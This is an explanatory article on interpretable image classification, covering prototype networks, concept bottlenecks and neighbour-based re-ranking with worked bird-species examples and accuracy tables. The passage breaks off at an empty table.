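# Explanations that change a model's predictions, and whether they can still check the model

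## Explanations given after a prediction and explanations that help make it

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. It may be a sentence, a highlighted part of an image or a few similar past cases. Many methods compute the explanation after the model has made its prediction, so the explanation can't change the answer. Other systems use the explanation to produce the answer. They may match the input to stored examples, check their first guesses against similar cases, or write out reasons before answering. Designers of these systems usually hope that the extra step will make the model more accurate and help people who see it tell when the model has gone wrong. Researchers disagree about whether one explanation can do both. The disagreement is easiest to follow on a small task, naming the species of a bird in a photograph.

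### From a photograph to a species

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. One that identifies bird species might be given a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a small brown American bird that looks much like a Brewer's sparrow. This classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on thousands of labelled photographs until the outputs mostly match the labels.

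Most of the chain reduces the pixels to a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the list has 2,048 entries. The list is useful because photographs with similar content get similar lists, even if no single entry corresponds to anything a birdwatcher would recognise. The last step converts the feature vector into a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each species. The scores add up to 1, and the species with the highest score is the prediction. A score of 0.9 means that the network strongly favours a species, but the chance that it is right may be far below 90%.

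A feature vector also gives each photograph a position, like map coordinates but with 2,048 numbers instead of two. The nearest neighbour of a new photograph is the training photograph whose position is closest to it. Which one is closest depends on the network. If the feature vector contains no information about the stripe on a bird's crown, two birds that differ only in that stripe will count as close.

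Many experiments on this subject use the bird photographs that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) assembled in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, usually called CUB-200. The collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 5,994 normally used for training and 5,794 for testing. Each photograph is labelled with the positions of 15 body parts and with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The collection suits research on explanations because the species often differ in details that a person can point to, such as eye colour, but most people could not name the bird unaided. Wah and colleagues warn that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which researchers commonly pretrain image networks, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

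### Four places for an explanation

Suppose a classifier gives the sparrow photograph a confidence of 0.45 for Brewer's sparrow and 0.40 for clay-colored sparrow, with the rest spread over other species. (The figures are invented.) The classifier predicts Brewer's sparrow, which is wrong. How an explanation can help with this error depends on whether it is given after the prediction or used to make it.

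An after-the-fact explanation, which the literature often calls post-hoc, is produced once the model has made its prediction. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system of this kind for CUB-200. A classifier picks the species, and a second network receives the photograph and the chosen label and writes a sentence. For a western grebe, the sentence mentions "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". Training rewarded sentences from which another network could work out the species, which favours features that distinguish one bird from the rest. Given our sparrow and the label "Brewer's sparrow", such a system would write a sentence supporting that label. The sentence has no effect on the classifier's prediction.

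Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection" explanations, which describe how a network arrived at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose to produce justifications because these are more useful to non-experts. They also point out that the sentences in their training data were descriptions of birds. Nobody had written them as reasons for a classification or as reports on the inside of a network.

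A built-in explanation is instead an intermediate step in the calculation that produces the answer. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that stores prototypes, which are small parts of training photographs, and scores how strongly each one is present somewhere in a new photograph. The network identifies the species from a weighted sum of these scores, so it cannot produce an answer without them. In the paper's worked example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head, so the comparison of heads favours the correct species. Chen and colleagues contrast built-in explanations with after-the-fact methods, which in their view do not show how a network actually reaches its decision.

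A third possibility is to let the classifier answer and then revise the answer. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) leave an existing classifier unchanged and take its ten most probable species. For each species, they fetch the training photograph nearest to the input. A separate network, the comparator, scores from 0 to 1 whether the input and each photograph show the same class, and the system multiplies the classifier's confidence by that score. If the comparator gives our sparrow 0.3 against the Brewer's neighbour and 0.8 against the clay-colored one, the products are 0.135 and 0.32, so the clay-colored sparrow, the right answer, now ranks first. This neighbour re-ranking explains the correction but not why the classifier originally ranked Brewer's sparrow first, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.

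Finally, one network can produce both the answer and a written reason for it, which is called self-rationalization. A language model that accepts images could reply that the bird is a clay-colored sparrow because of the pale stripe along its crown. Language models generate text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, so the reason can change the answer only if it comes first, as in a chain of thought. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, contrast this approach with earlier systems, which relied on a separate explainer that might have almost no information about the model it explained. When the same weights generate the answer and the reason, the reason can in principle draw on whatever produced the answer.

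Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, observe that a large enough model trained both to label examples and to imitate human reasons could learn the two skills with little connection between them. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, raises a similar concern about two actual networks that classify lung nodules as cancerous or not and also score visual attributes such as roundness and texture. Their designers presented the attribute scores as an explanation of the diagnosis because both outputs branch off from the same early layers. Elton objects that they offered no evidence that the scores had anything to do with the diagnosis.

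### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for discussing that objection come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models whose definitions also apply to images. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either without being the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and runs alongside a model. The generator is trained to produce plausible explanations, but nothing in the set-up guarantees that they are faithful.

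In *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) report that an earlier model, which wrote sentences to explain bird classifications, mentioned an "orange beak" on a Pigeon Guillemot whose beak was black in the photograph. They explain that if a feature is common in a species, the model may learn to mention it whether or not it appears in the image. To reduce such errors, they added a critic that ranks candidate sentences by how well their phrases match regions of the image. On 100 test photographs, 85% of the attributes in the chosen sentences matched the image, compared with 79% when the system ranked sentences by fluency alone. The critic therefore makes the sentences describe the bird more accurately, but this result doesn't show whether the classifier used any of those features.

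An explanation can describe a bird correctly and still give the wrong reason for a classifier's prediction. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, and a classifier trained on these pictures comes to rely on the background. Suppose such a classifier labels a duck on a lake correctly, and an explainer adds "because it has webbed feet and a flat bill". The duck has both, but the classifier based its label on the lake. Even an expert couldn't discover this from the sentence and the photograph alone. Discovering it takes an intervention, such as pasting the same duck into a forest and seeing whether the label changes.

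Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judges kept out of tests of faithfulness, since people can judge only plausibility. They also reject improved human performance as evidence of faithfulness, and use a thought experiment to show why. Suppose that a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be useful, but it can also do serious harm, as when a judge weighs a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying reasons for the model's own. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they would rather ask how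 faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs.

### What an independent check requires

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of how the classifier arrived at Brewer's sparrow helps a birdwatcher catch an error only if they can see where the reasoning went wrong. Someone who cannot tell the two sparrows apart needs an independent check, meaning a source of evidence that can be right when the model is wrong. People use "independent" for at least three different properties, and a check may have one without the others.

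One way an explanation can help make a prediction is by adding information that the model's input lacks. For example, the date and place of a photograph can separate species that look the same. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2019) reports that combining this information with an image classifier's scores made classification more accurate.

A check may also differ from the model statistically, by making different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, both models accept 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement between them exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If the better model errs only where the other does, both accept 5% of false claims and disagreement exposes none of the better model's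 errors, even though each model's accuracy is the same in both cases.

Training incentives can also differ. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to a language model and rewards it only for accurate answers about what the model's ordinary assistant role does, while the assistant role is rewarded for other things.

These properties don't always occur together. The observer has different incentives from the assistant but shares all its weights by design, so that it has access to the computation it reports on. Two language models from rival companies have no stake in each other's reputation, yet they may be wrong about the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so among the more accurate models. The place and date of a sighting are new information, but they will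 support the wrong species if a sparrow has strayed outside its usual range.

The comparator that corrected the sparrow prediction is harder to categorize. It uses labelled photographs that the classifier does not use when it makes a prediction. But Nguyen and colleagues started it from the classifier's feature layers, used the classifier's rankings to choose its training pairs, and note that the initial ranking can influence its scores. Only measurement can show how far its mistakes differ from the classifier's.

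An explanation given after a prediction is at least separate from the answer, so the two can fail to match. They are less separate when the explanation helps produce the answer. If the comparator had scored the wrong neighbour highly, the system would have returned the wrong species and displayed, as its evidence, a photograph that seemed to support it. Chen and colleagues count it as a strength that their explanations take part in the classification. Jacovi and Goldberg reply to this whole family of methods that "inherently interpretable" is a claim people must verify before relying on it. This leaves open whether an explanation that changes the answer can still be used to check the model, or whether it needs checking too.

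## The case for explanations that are part of the calculation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when a decision can badly hurt someone, the people making it should use a model whose own calculation is the explanation, rather than a model they cannot follow plus an explanation computed afterwards. Rudin also helped design the prototype network that scored the sparrow's head.

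Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If the explanation were completely faithful to the black box, the two would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. Anyone who still needs both must therefore have an explanation that differs from the black box somewhere, so Rudin concludes that "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and in Rudin's view people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

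Running both models on the same case shows when their outputs differ, but it is harder to notice when they reach the same output in different ways. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. Its explanation for a prediction would then be "because they are black", even though race played no direct part in the original model's prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

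The claim that "explanations must be wrong" seems too strong for an explanation that does not try to stand in for the whole model. The statement that a classifier changes its label when someone moves the duck from the lake to the forest can be entirely accurate while covering very little of what the classifier computes. Rudin also objects that partial explanations often leave out what the user needs. In one example, two heat maps of the same dog photograph mark the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they don't show why a network would choose either label. And if the black box has a fault, its owner has to troubleshoot both the black box and the model that explains it.

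Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate than black boxes, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. That expectation leads many people to accept black boxes. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin suggests that such models may be common because many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one.

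Photographs are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin and the other designers of the prototype network, ProtoPNet, wanted to show that a readable calculation was possible for photographs too.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network, minus its last step. This part turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph and contains a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. ProtoPNet also stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species in CUB-200. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid.

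The network compares every prototype with all 49 patches. For each pair it computes the squared distance d², by subtracting one vector from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a very small constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. The score falls toward zero as the distance grows. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype, so a head can match a head prototype wherever it appears in the picture. The sparrow's head scored 3.954 against the clay-colored prototype and 1.447 against the Brewer's one, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

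The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. Suppose the network has only two species, with one head prototype each. The best patch lies at d² = 0.1 from the clay-colored prototype, which gives a score of about 2.4, and at d² = 1 from the Brewer's prototype, which gives about 0.69. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the totals are also 2.4 and 0.69. To turn these totals into confidence scores, the network raises *e* to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives 0.85 for clay-colored sparrow and 0.15 for Brewer's. The real network does the same with ten prototypes per species. In Chen and colleagues' example, a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for a prototypical head of its species and 4.392 for a prototypical wing, and these scores go into the species' total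 with the others.

Anyone can check this part of the calculation with a pocket calculator, because the patches, scores and weights shown are the ones the model used to produce its answer. Rudin calls these "the actual computations of the model".

### How the prototypes come to be pictures

Nobody tells ProtoPNet what a head or a wing is. Training uses only photographs and species names, and it has three stages.

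In the first stage, Chen and colleagues train the image network and the prototypes together. They keep the last layer fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. They add two penalties to the usual one for wrong answers. The first shrinks when every training photograph has some patch close to a prototype of its own species, and the second shrinks as patches move away from the prototypes of other species. Together, the added penalties favour prototypes that are typical of one species and rare in others.

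At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no picture attached. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species. The network can then display the patch that the vector came from.

The swap could change some predictions, because it moves every prototype a little. Chen and colleagues prove that small moves do not change a correct prediction if the winning species was far enough ahead. But with ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of about 14 points, more than twice the score of the woodpecker's head. When the lead is smaller, only a test can show whether the swap makes predictions worse.

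In the third stage they adjust only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. They want the network to rely on positive matches rather than on reasoning such as "this is a Brewer's sparrow because part of it does not look like a clay-colored one".

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of research on such networks, gives the usual grounds for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are facts about the design, but the third has to be tested, because the layers that turn pixels into vectors are as opaque as those of any other network. Two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike to a person, and Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) give examples in *On the Interpretability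 of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*.

### Later prototype networks

Part of that problem may come from how ProtoPNet learns. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of clip-art pictures in two classes, those with a sun or a dog and those with neither. ProtoPNet's training pulls pictures of the same class towards the same prototypes, so a single prototype could end up matching both suns and dogs, which would classify the pictures well but make no sense to a person.

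PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels. Nauta and colleagues make two altered copies of each picture, which a person would still consider similar, and train the network to assign matching patches in the two copies to the same prototype. They then connect the prototypes to the classes. Classes can share prototypes, most of the weights are zero, and none is negative, so a match can only add evidence for a class. If a picture matches no prototype, every class has a total near zero and the network can return no class, whereas ProtoPNet would still name a species.

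*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness. ProtoPNet displays a prototype as a rectangle, which may contain several features without showing which of them matters. The paper's model, ProtoViT, builds each prototype from several small pieces. These can match patches arranged differently from the original, as long as the patches are close together, so a prototype can still match when the bird's pose changes. Training can also drop pieces that a prototype does not need. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer, a newer type of image network than the one in ProtoPNet.

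Ma and colleagues, who include Rudin, keep the projection step and criticise transformer-based rivals that skip it. They argue that without projection or something equivalent, a prototype is an arbitrary vector that could be any distance from the nearest training patch, so displaying that patch would not explain the model's reasoning. On this view, adding a prototype layer does not by itself make a network more interpretable.

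Two designs from 2026 move further from the original method. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) keeps an already trained image network unchanged and sorts its patch vectors into a "codebook", a fixed list of typical vectors that act as prototypes. It then trains a new last layer on how strongly each codebook entry is present. Training takes less computation because the large image network doesn't change, and the method can handle the full ImageNet collection, which most earlier prototype networks had handled poorly.

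*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reserves five output slots for each class before training, instead of learning prototypes. It trains the image network so that a picture of a bird fills the five slots for its species. The slots compete with one another at every location in the picture. Each slot takes its value from the single location where it scores highest, and the explanation shows those locations. This needs one stage of training and no extra penalties. OPAL's designers also call it interpretable by design, but it has no projection step, so it would seem to fail the test that Ma and colleagues set. Researchers who agree that explanations should be built in still disagree about what qualifies.

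The table gives accuracy on CUB-200, in percent, for several of these models and for the same underlying network without prototypes.

| Model | Underlying network | With prototypes | Without | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 84.2 | Carretero and colleagues |
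| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 | 84.2 | Carretero and colleagues |
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | 85.4 | 86.9 | Janusz and colleagues |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 | 88.4 | Janusz and colleagues |

ProtoPNet's results range from a gain of 2.9 points to a loss of 3.5, depending on the underlying network. The apparent gains of PIP-Net and OPAL are somewhat doubtful because they depend on how well the ordinary network was trained. Carretero and colleagues report 84.2% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, while Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% for the same design, which is higher than any prototype network in the table. On ImageNet, ProtoQuant reaches 77.86% with a ResNet-50, compared with 80.85% for the ordinary version. A prototype layer now seems to lower accuracy by a few points at most. This is close to what Rudin predicted, though it doesn't show that there is no loss.

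### Concept bottlenecks

A prototype network displays a patch and leaves the viewer to work out what is special about it, such as its stripe, colour or texture. A concept bottleneck uses named properties that people choose in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks and tried it on two tasks. One was naming birds in CUB-200, with 112 of the yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The other was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, where the concepts were ten ratings that radiologists use, such as how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs (small outgrowths of bone).

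The model has two parts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls the concept encoder and the label predictor. The concept encoder, *g*, takes the image *x* and predicts a value for every concept. The label predictor, *f*, takes only those values and predicts the answer, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Two X-rays with the same predicted concept values must therefore get the same grade.

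Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the concept encoder learns to predict the concepts from images, and the label predictor learns to predict the answer from the true concept values that people supplied. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the concept encoder learns first. The label predictor then learns from the encoder's output, mistakes included, and can adapt to them.
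- In joint training, both parts learn at once. The training objective is the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a number that the designer picks. A large λ keeps the concept values close to their names. As λ approaches zero, the model turns into an ordinary network whose middle layer can contain anything.

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 of a grade with joint or sequential training, and 0.441 for an ordinary network. But on the birds, the ordinary network was more accurate. It got 17.5% of the species wrong, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for the other two training methods.

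In one test, the bottleneck models did clearly better than an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in the same type of place during training, and then changed the places for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got between 48% and 50% wrong. This is probably because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training pictures of black wings had many different backgrounds and the background was a poor guide to the attribute. The bottleneck models still got about half the birds wrong, so they had not stopped using the background altogether.

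### Correcting the answer through the explanation

Suppose a label predictor uses only two concepts, each rated from 0 to 3, and averages the ratings to get the arthritis grade. (The real one was a small neural network with ten inputs.) For one knee, the concept encoder gives 1 for joint-space narrowing and 3 for bone spurs, so the grade is 2. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She changes the 3 to a 0, the label predictor runs again, and the grade drops to 0.5.

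Someone who finds a mistake in a built-in explanation can fix it, and the model's answer changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, and it is the strongest point in favour of built-in explanations. Correcting an explanation written afterwards, such as the sentence about the orange beak, would not change the classifier's label.

Some designs that look much like a bottleneck do not calculate the answer from the concepts they predict. One common design predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same early layers, as in the lung-nodule networks that Elton criticised. Koh and colleagues found that a model of this type was the most accurate on the birds, with 16.2% wrong, but changing its concept values does not change its answer. Another approach trains a probe, a small extra model, to predict the concepts from a finished network's internal numbers. Probes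 got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to alter the internal numbers to change one concept and nothing else. A radiologist could learn that the network had probably detected a narrow joint space and still not know whether this had affected the grade.

A user could ignore the model and give her own answer, so correcting a concept is more useful when the concept is easier to judge than the answer. A birdwatcher, for example, may see the colour of a wing but not know the species. The correction also brings in evidence from outside the model. What the birdwatcher sees is an independent check on the concept encoder, and the bottleneck lets that evidence change the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that the user doesn't have to wait for a mistake. A radiologist who already knows that a patient has bone spurs can enter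 this as a hint at the start.

A prototype network allows a more lasting correction. Rudin describes researchers who noticed that their network was relying on the word "portable", which appeared in some X-ray images because of the type of machine that took them. Rudin grants that an after-the-fact explanation might also have exposed this, but in a prototype network people can then remove the faulty reason from the calculation. In the two-species example, suppose that Brewer's sparrow has a second prototype, which shows a twig. If the new photograph contains a similar twig at d² = 0.1, the prototype adds 2.4 to the Brewer's total, and Brewer's sparrow wins by 3.09 to 2.4. Someone who sees the twig among the reasons can set its weight to zero. The Brewer's total then falls back to 0.69, the answer becomes clay-colored sparrow, and the prototype no longer affects predictions for later photographs.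 ProtoQuant's designers describe the same operation for their codebook, where it requires no retraining.

Correcting a model's concepts does not always improve its predictions, even when the concepts are part of the calculation. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model for the X-rays with λ at only 0.01, which gave the grade far more weight than the concepts. When they replaced its concept values with the true ones, its error rose slightly. The model's values no longer measured exactly the concepts they were named for, and the label predictor had learned to use whatever they did measure. Independent training gave the best results once every concept was corrected, because its label predictor had learned from true values, but slightly worse results with no corrections. Accuracy alone did not show which models would respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore treats interventions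 as a separate test, on the grounds that a model whose answers do not improve when it is given the true concepts is not using them as an expert would.

A bottleneck model can also lose accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. Designers often add a second path from the image straight to the answer. This can restore accuracy, but it weakens the case for the bottleneck because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the second path may carry information about the concept that the user has just corrected.

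The benefits of correction were measured in simulations, where the corrections came from the dataset's own labels and no radiologist or birdwatcher had to notice that a concept was wrong. Concepts were corrected in a fixed order for the X-rays and a random order for the birds. On the X-rays, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, although a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, such as everything about wing colour. The bird figures are optimistic because Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the attribute labels by giving every bird of a species the same values, so each correction also carried information about the correct species.

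## The case for explanations as a second look

In a concept bottleneck, a person has to notice a mistake before the model can correct it. Other systems make corrections automatically. Before choosing a label, they compare the new photograph with labelled ones from the training set, and show the user the ones they used. This is much as a birdwatcher whose first guess is Brewer's sparrow might check a field guide, find that the clay-colored sparrow is a better match, and change the answer. The birdwatcher can then use the same pictures to explain the answer to a friend.

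An ordinary classifier does not use its training photographs after training. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, argue that it is useful to "look back" at them when an image is hard or unusual. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, add that knowledge stored in weights is almost impossible to edit. If a system instead answers by finding similar images in a database, its owner can see which ones led to a mistake and delete them or reduce their influence. On ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues counted how often each training image contributed to a wrong answer about other training images, then reduced the influence of the worst ones. This raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1% without retraining.

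The simplest system of this kind is a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, or kNN. It finds the k training images whose feature vectors are most similar to that of the new image, and returns their most common label. Those images are a built-in explanation, since their labels determine the answer. But a feature vector summarises the whole picture, including the background. Nguyen and colleagues show a kNN classifier labelling an ibex (a wild goat) as a parachute because the photograph has the same clouds and blue sky as many parachute pictures.

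### Voting after a closer comparison

To avoid such errors, they designed two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare images in more detail before the vote. Both work in three steps:

1. They rank the training images by how similar their feature vectors are to that of the new photograph, and keep the 50 nearest.
2. They divide the new photograph and each of the 50 into 49 patches, pick out five pairs of matching patches, and re-rank the 50 images by how well those pairs match.
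3. They return the most common label among the top 20.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 20 images nearest to the ibex photograph are 11 parachutes, 6 ibexes and 3 other things, so a kNN classifier predicts "parachute". The other 30 images on the shortlist include more ibexes. If the patches that show horns and legs match well, re-ranking might leave 12 ibexes and 5 parachutes in the top 20. The prediction then becomes "ibex", with 60% confidence (12 out of 20). The user sees five of the ibex images with the matching patches marked, but none of the parachute images that counted against this answer.

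The two classifiers match patches differently. EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, named after the problem of moving piles of earth into holes with as little work as possible. Each patch of the new photograph is a pile, and each patch of the training image is a hole. A patch that resembles the other image as a whole gets a bigger pile or hole, so it counts for more. Moving earth between two patches costs *d* per unit, where *d* is the difference between their vectors, and *f* is the amount moved. An algorithm finds the amounts that make the total cost as small as possible:

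total cost = sum of *d* × *f* over all pairs of patches

EMD-Corr then keeps the five pairs with the largest *f* and adds up their *d* × *f* values. A smaller sum means a closer match. CHM-Corr works in the opposite order. A separate network, trained to find corresponding points in two pictures, first matches every patch to one in the other picture. CHM-Corr then discards the patches that seem irrelevant and adds up the similarities of the five best remaining pairs.

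Nguyen and colleagues chose five pairs partly because nine or more made the display too crowded and three gave viewers too little information. Using five pairs instead of all 2,401 changed EMD-Corr's accuracy little: it scored 74.93% instead of 74.59% on ImageNet, and 84.98% instead of 85.42% on CUB-200.

The table compares both classifiers with kNN and with ResNet-50, the network that supplied the feature vectors. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

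| Test images | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| Artworks, cartoons and similar (ImageNet-R) | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| Photographs altered to fool classifiers (DAmageNet) | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Photographs with an adversarial patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
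| Birds (CUB-200) | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |

An adversarial patch is a small image designed to mislead a classifier when it appears in a picture. These patches were meant to make ResNet-50 label everything as a toaster.

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr lost 1 to 2 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and gained 1 to 5 points on the altered or unusual ones. The re-ranking accounts for only part of the gain. On artworks, kNN was no better than ResNet-50, so the improvement of about 1.5 points came from the re-ranking. On adversarial patches, kNN alone reached 59.30%, and the re-ranking added at most 0.56 points. That test may overstate the robustness of all three neighbour methods, because Nguyen and colleagues optimised the patches to fool ResNet-50's own output, not a vote among neighbours. On DAmageNet, even the best method got fewer than one image in ten right. In a smaller test on ObjectNet,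 another set of unusual photographs, EMD-Corr scored about the same as ResNet-50 and CHM-Corr scored about a point lower.

It is also unclear how often the re-ranking works by focusing on the right object. In one example, EMD-Corr matches a hen's head and neck and ignores the toaster patch beside it. But Nguyen and colleagues also built a version of CHM-Corr for birds that could use only patches showing five body parts, such as the beak and the tail. It classified 81.54% of the birds correctly, compared with 83.27% for the version that picked its own patches, which could include background. They conclude that the automatically chosen patches matter more to the classification than the body parts and do not necessarily cover the bird. If a method gains accuracy from background patches, it still has the problem with the ibex, although it shows the user those patches.

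### Checking the ten likeliest species

The same three researchers, with Valerie Chen, then designed PCNN, the system that corrected the sparrow label by re-ranking species. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr replace the classifier's last step with a vote, but PCNN starts from the classifier's answer. It multiplies the classifier's confidence in each of the ten most likely species by the comparator's score for the nearest training photograph.

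A species overtakes the classifier's favourite if the comparator's ratio in its favour is greater than the classifier's ratio against it. For example, if the classifier gives Brewer's sparrow a confidence of 0.50 and the clay-colored sparrow 0.40, the ratio is 1.25 to 1 for Brewer's. If the comparator then gives the clay-colored sparrow 0.90 and Brewer's 0.30, the ratio is 3 to 1 the other way. Multiplying confidence by comparator score gives 0.15 for Brewer's and 0.36 for the clay-colored sparrow, so the answer changes.

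Because the classifier's confidence is multiplied by the comparator's score, a confident answer takes much stronger evidence to reverse, whether it is right or wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labelled an American crow a shiny cowbird with 88% confidence. Its confidence in the correct label was at most 12%, so the comparator's score for the crow would have to be more than seven times its score for the cowbird to reverse the answer.

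The comparator has to learn which differences between two photographs matter. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on pairs of training photographs, about half of them from the same class. They matched each bird photograph with its ten nearest neighbours of the same species. For the mismatched pairs, they used the nearest photograph from each wrong species among the classifier's ten most likely. The two photographs in these mismatched pairs are hard to tell apart, which makes the pairs useful for training. When they used random species for the mismatched pairs instead, PCNN's accuracy on birds fell from 88.59% to 86.55%.

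Training the comparator is essential. Nguyen and colleagues also tried re-ranking the ten species without a comparator, by how close each neighbour's feature vector was to the input's. Only 60.20% of the answers were right, far below the classifier's own 85.83%. An earth mover's distance between patches did even worse, at 54.83%. They conclude that the classifier's features do not separate the most likely species well enough. The figures are surprisingly low, though, since a kNN vote among 20 neighbours got 85.46% with the same feature vectors. One neighbour per species may be too little evidence when the similarity measure is crude.

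### What the comparator adds

Nguyen and colleagues tested PCNN on ten classifiers for bird species, car models and dog breeds, and it improved all ten. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of them. The "comparator only" column shows the accuracy from choosing the class with the highest comparator score among the classifier's ten most likely classes, without using the classifier's confidence scores to choose among them.

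| Classifier | Alone | Comparator only | PCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
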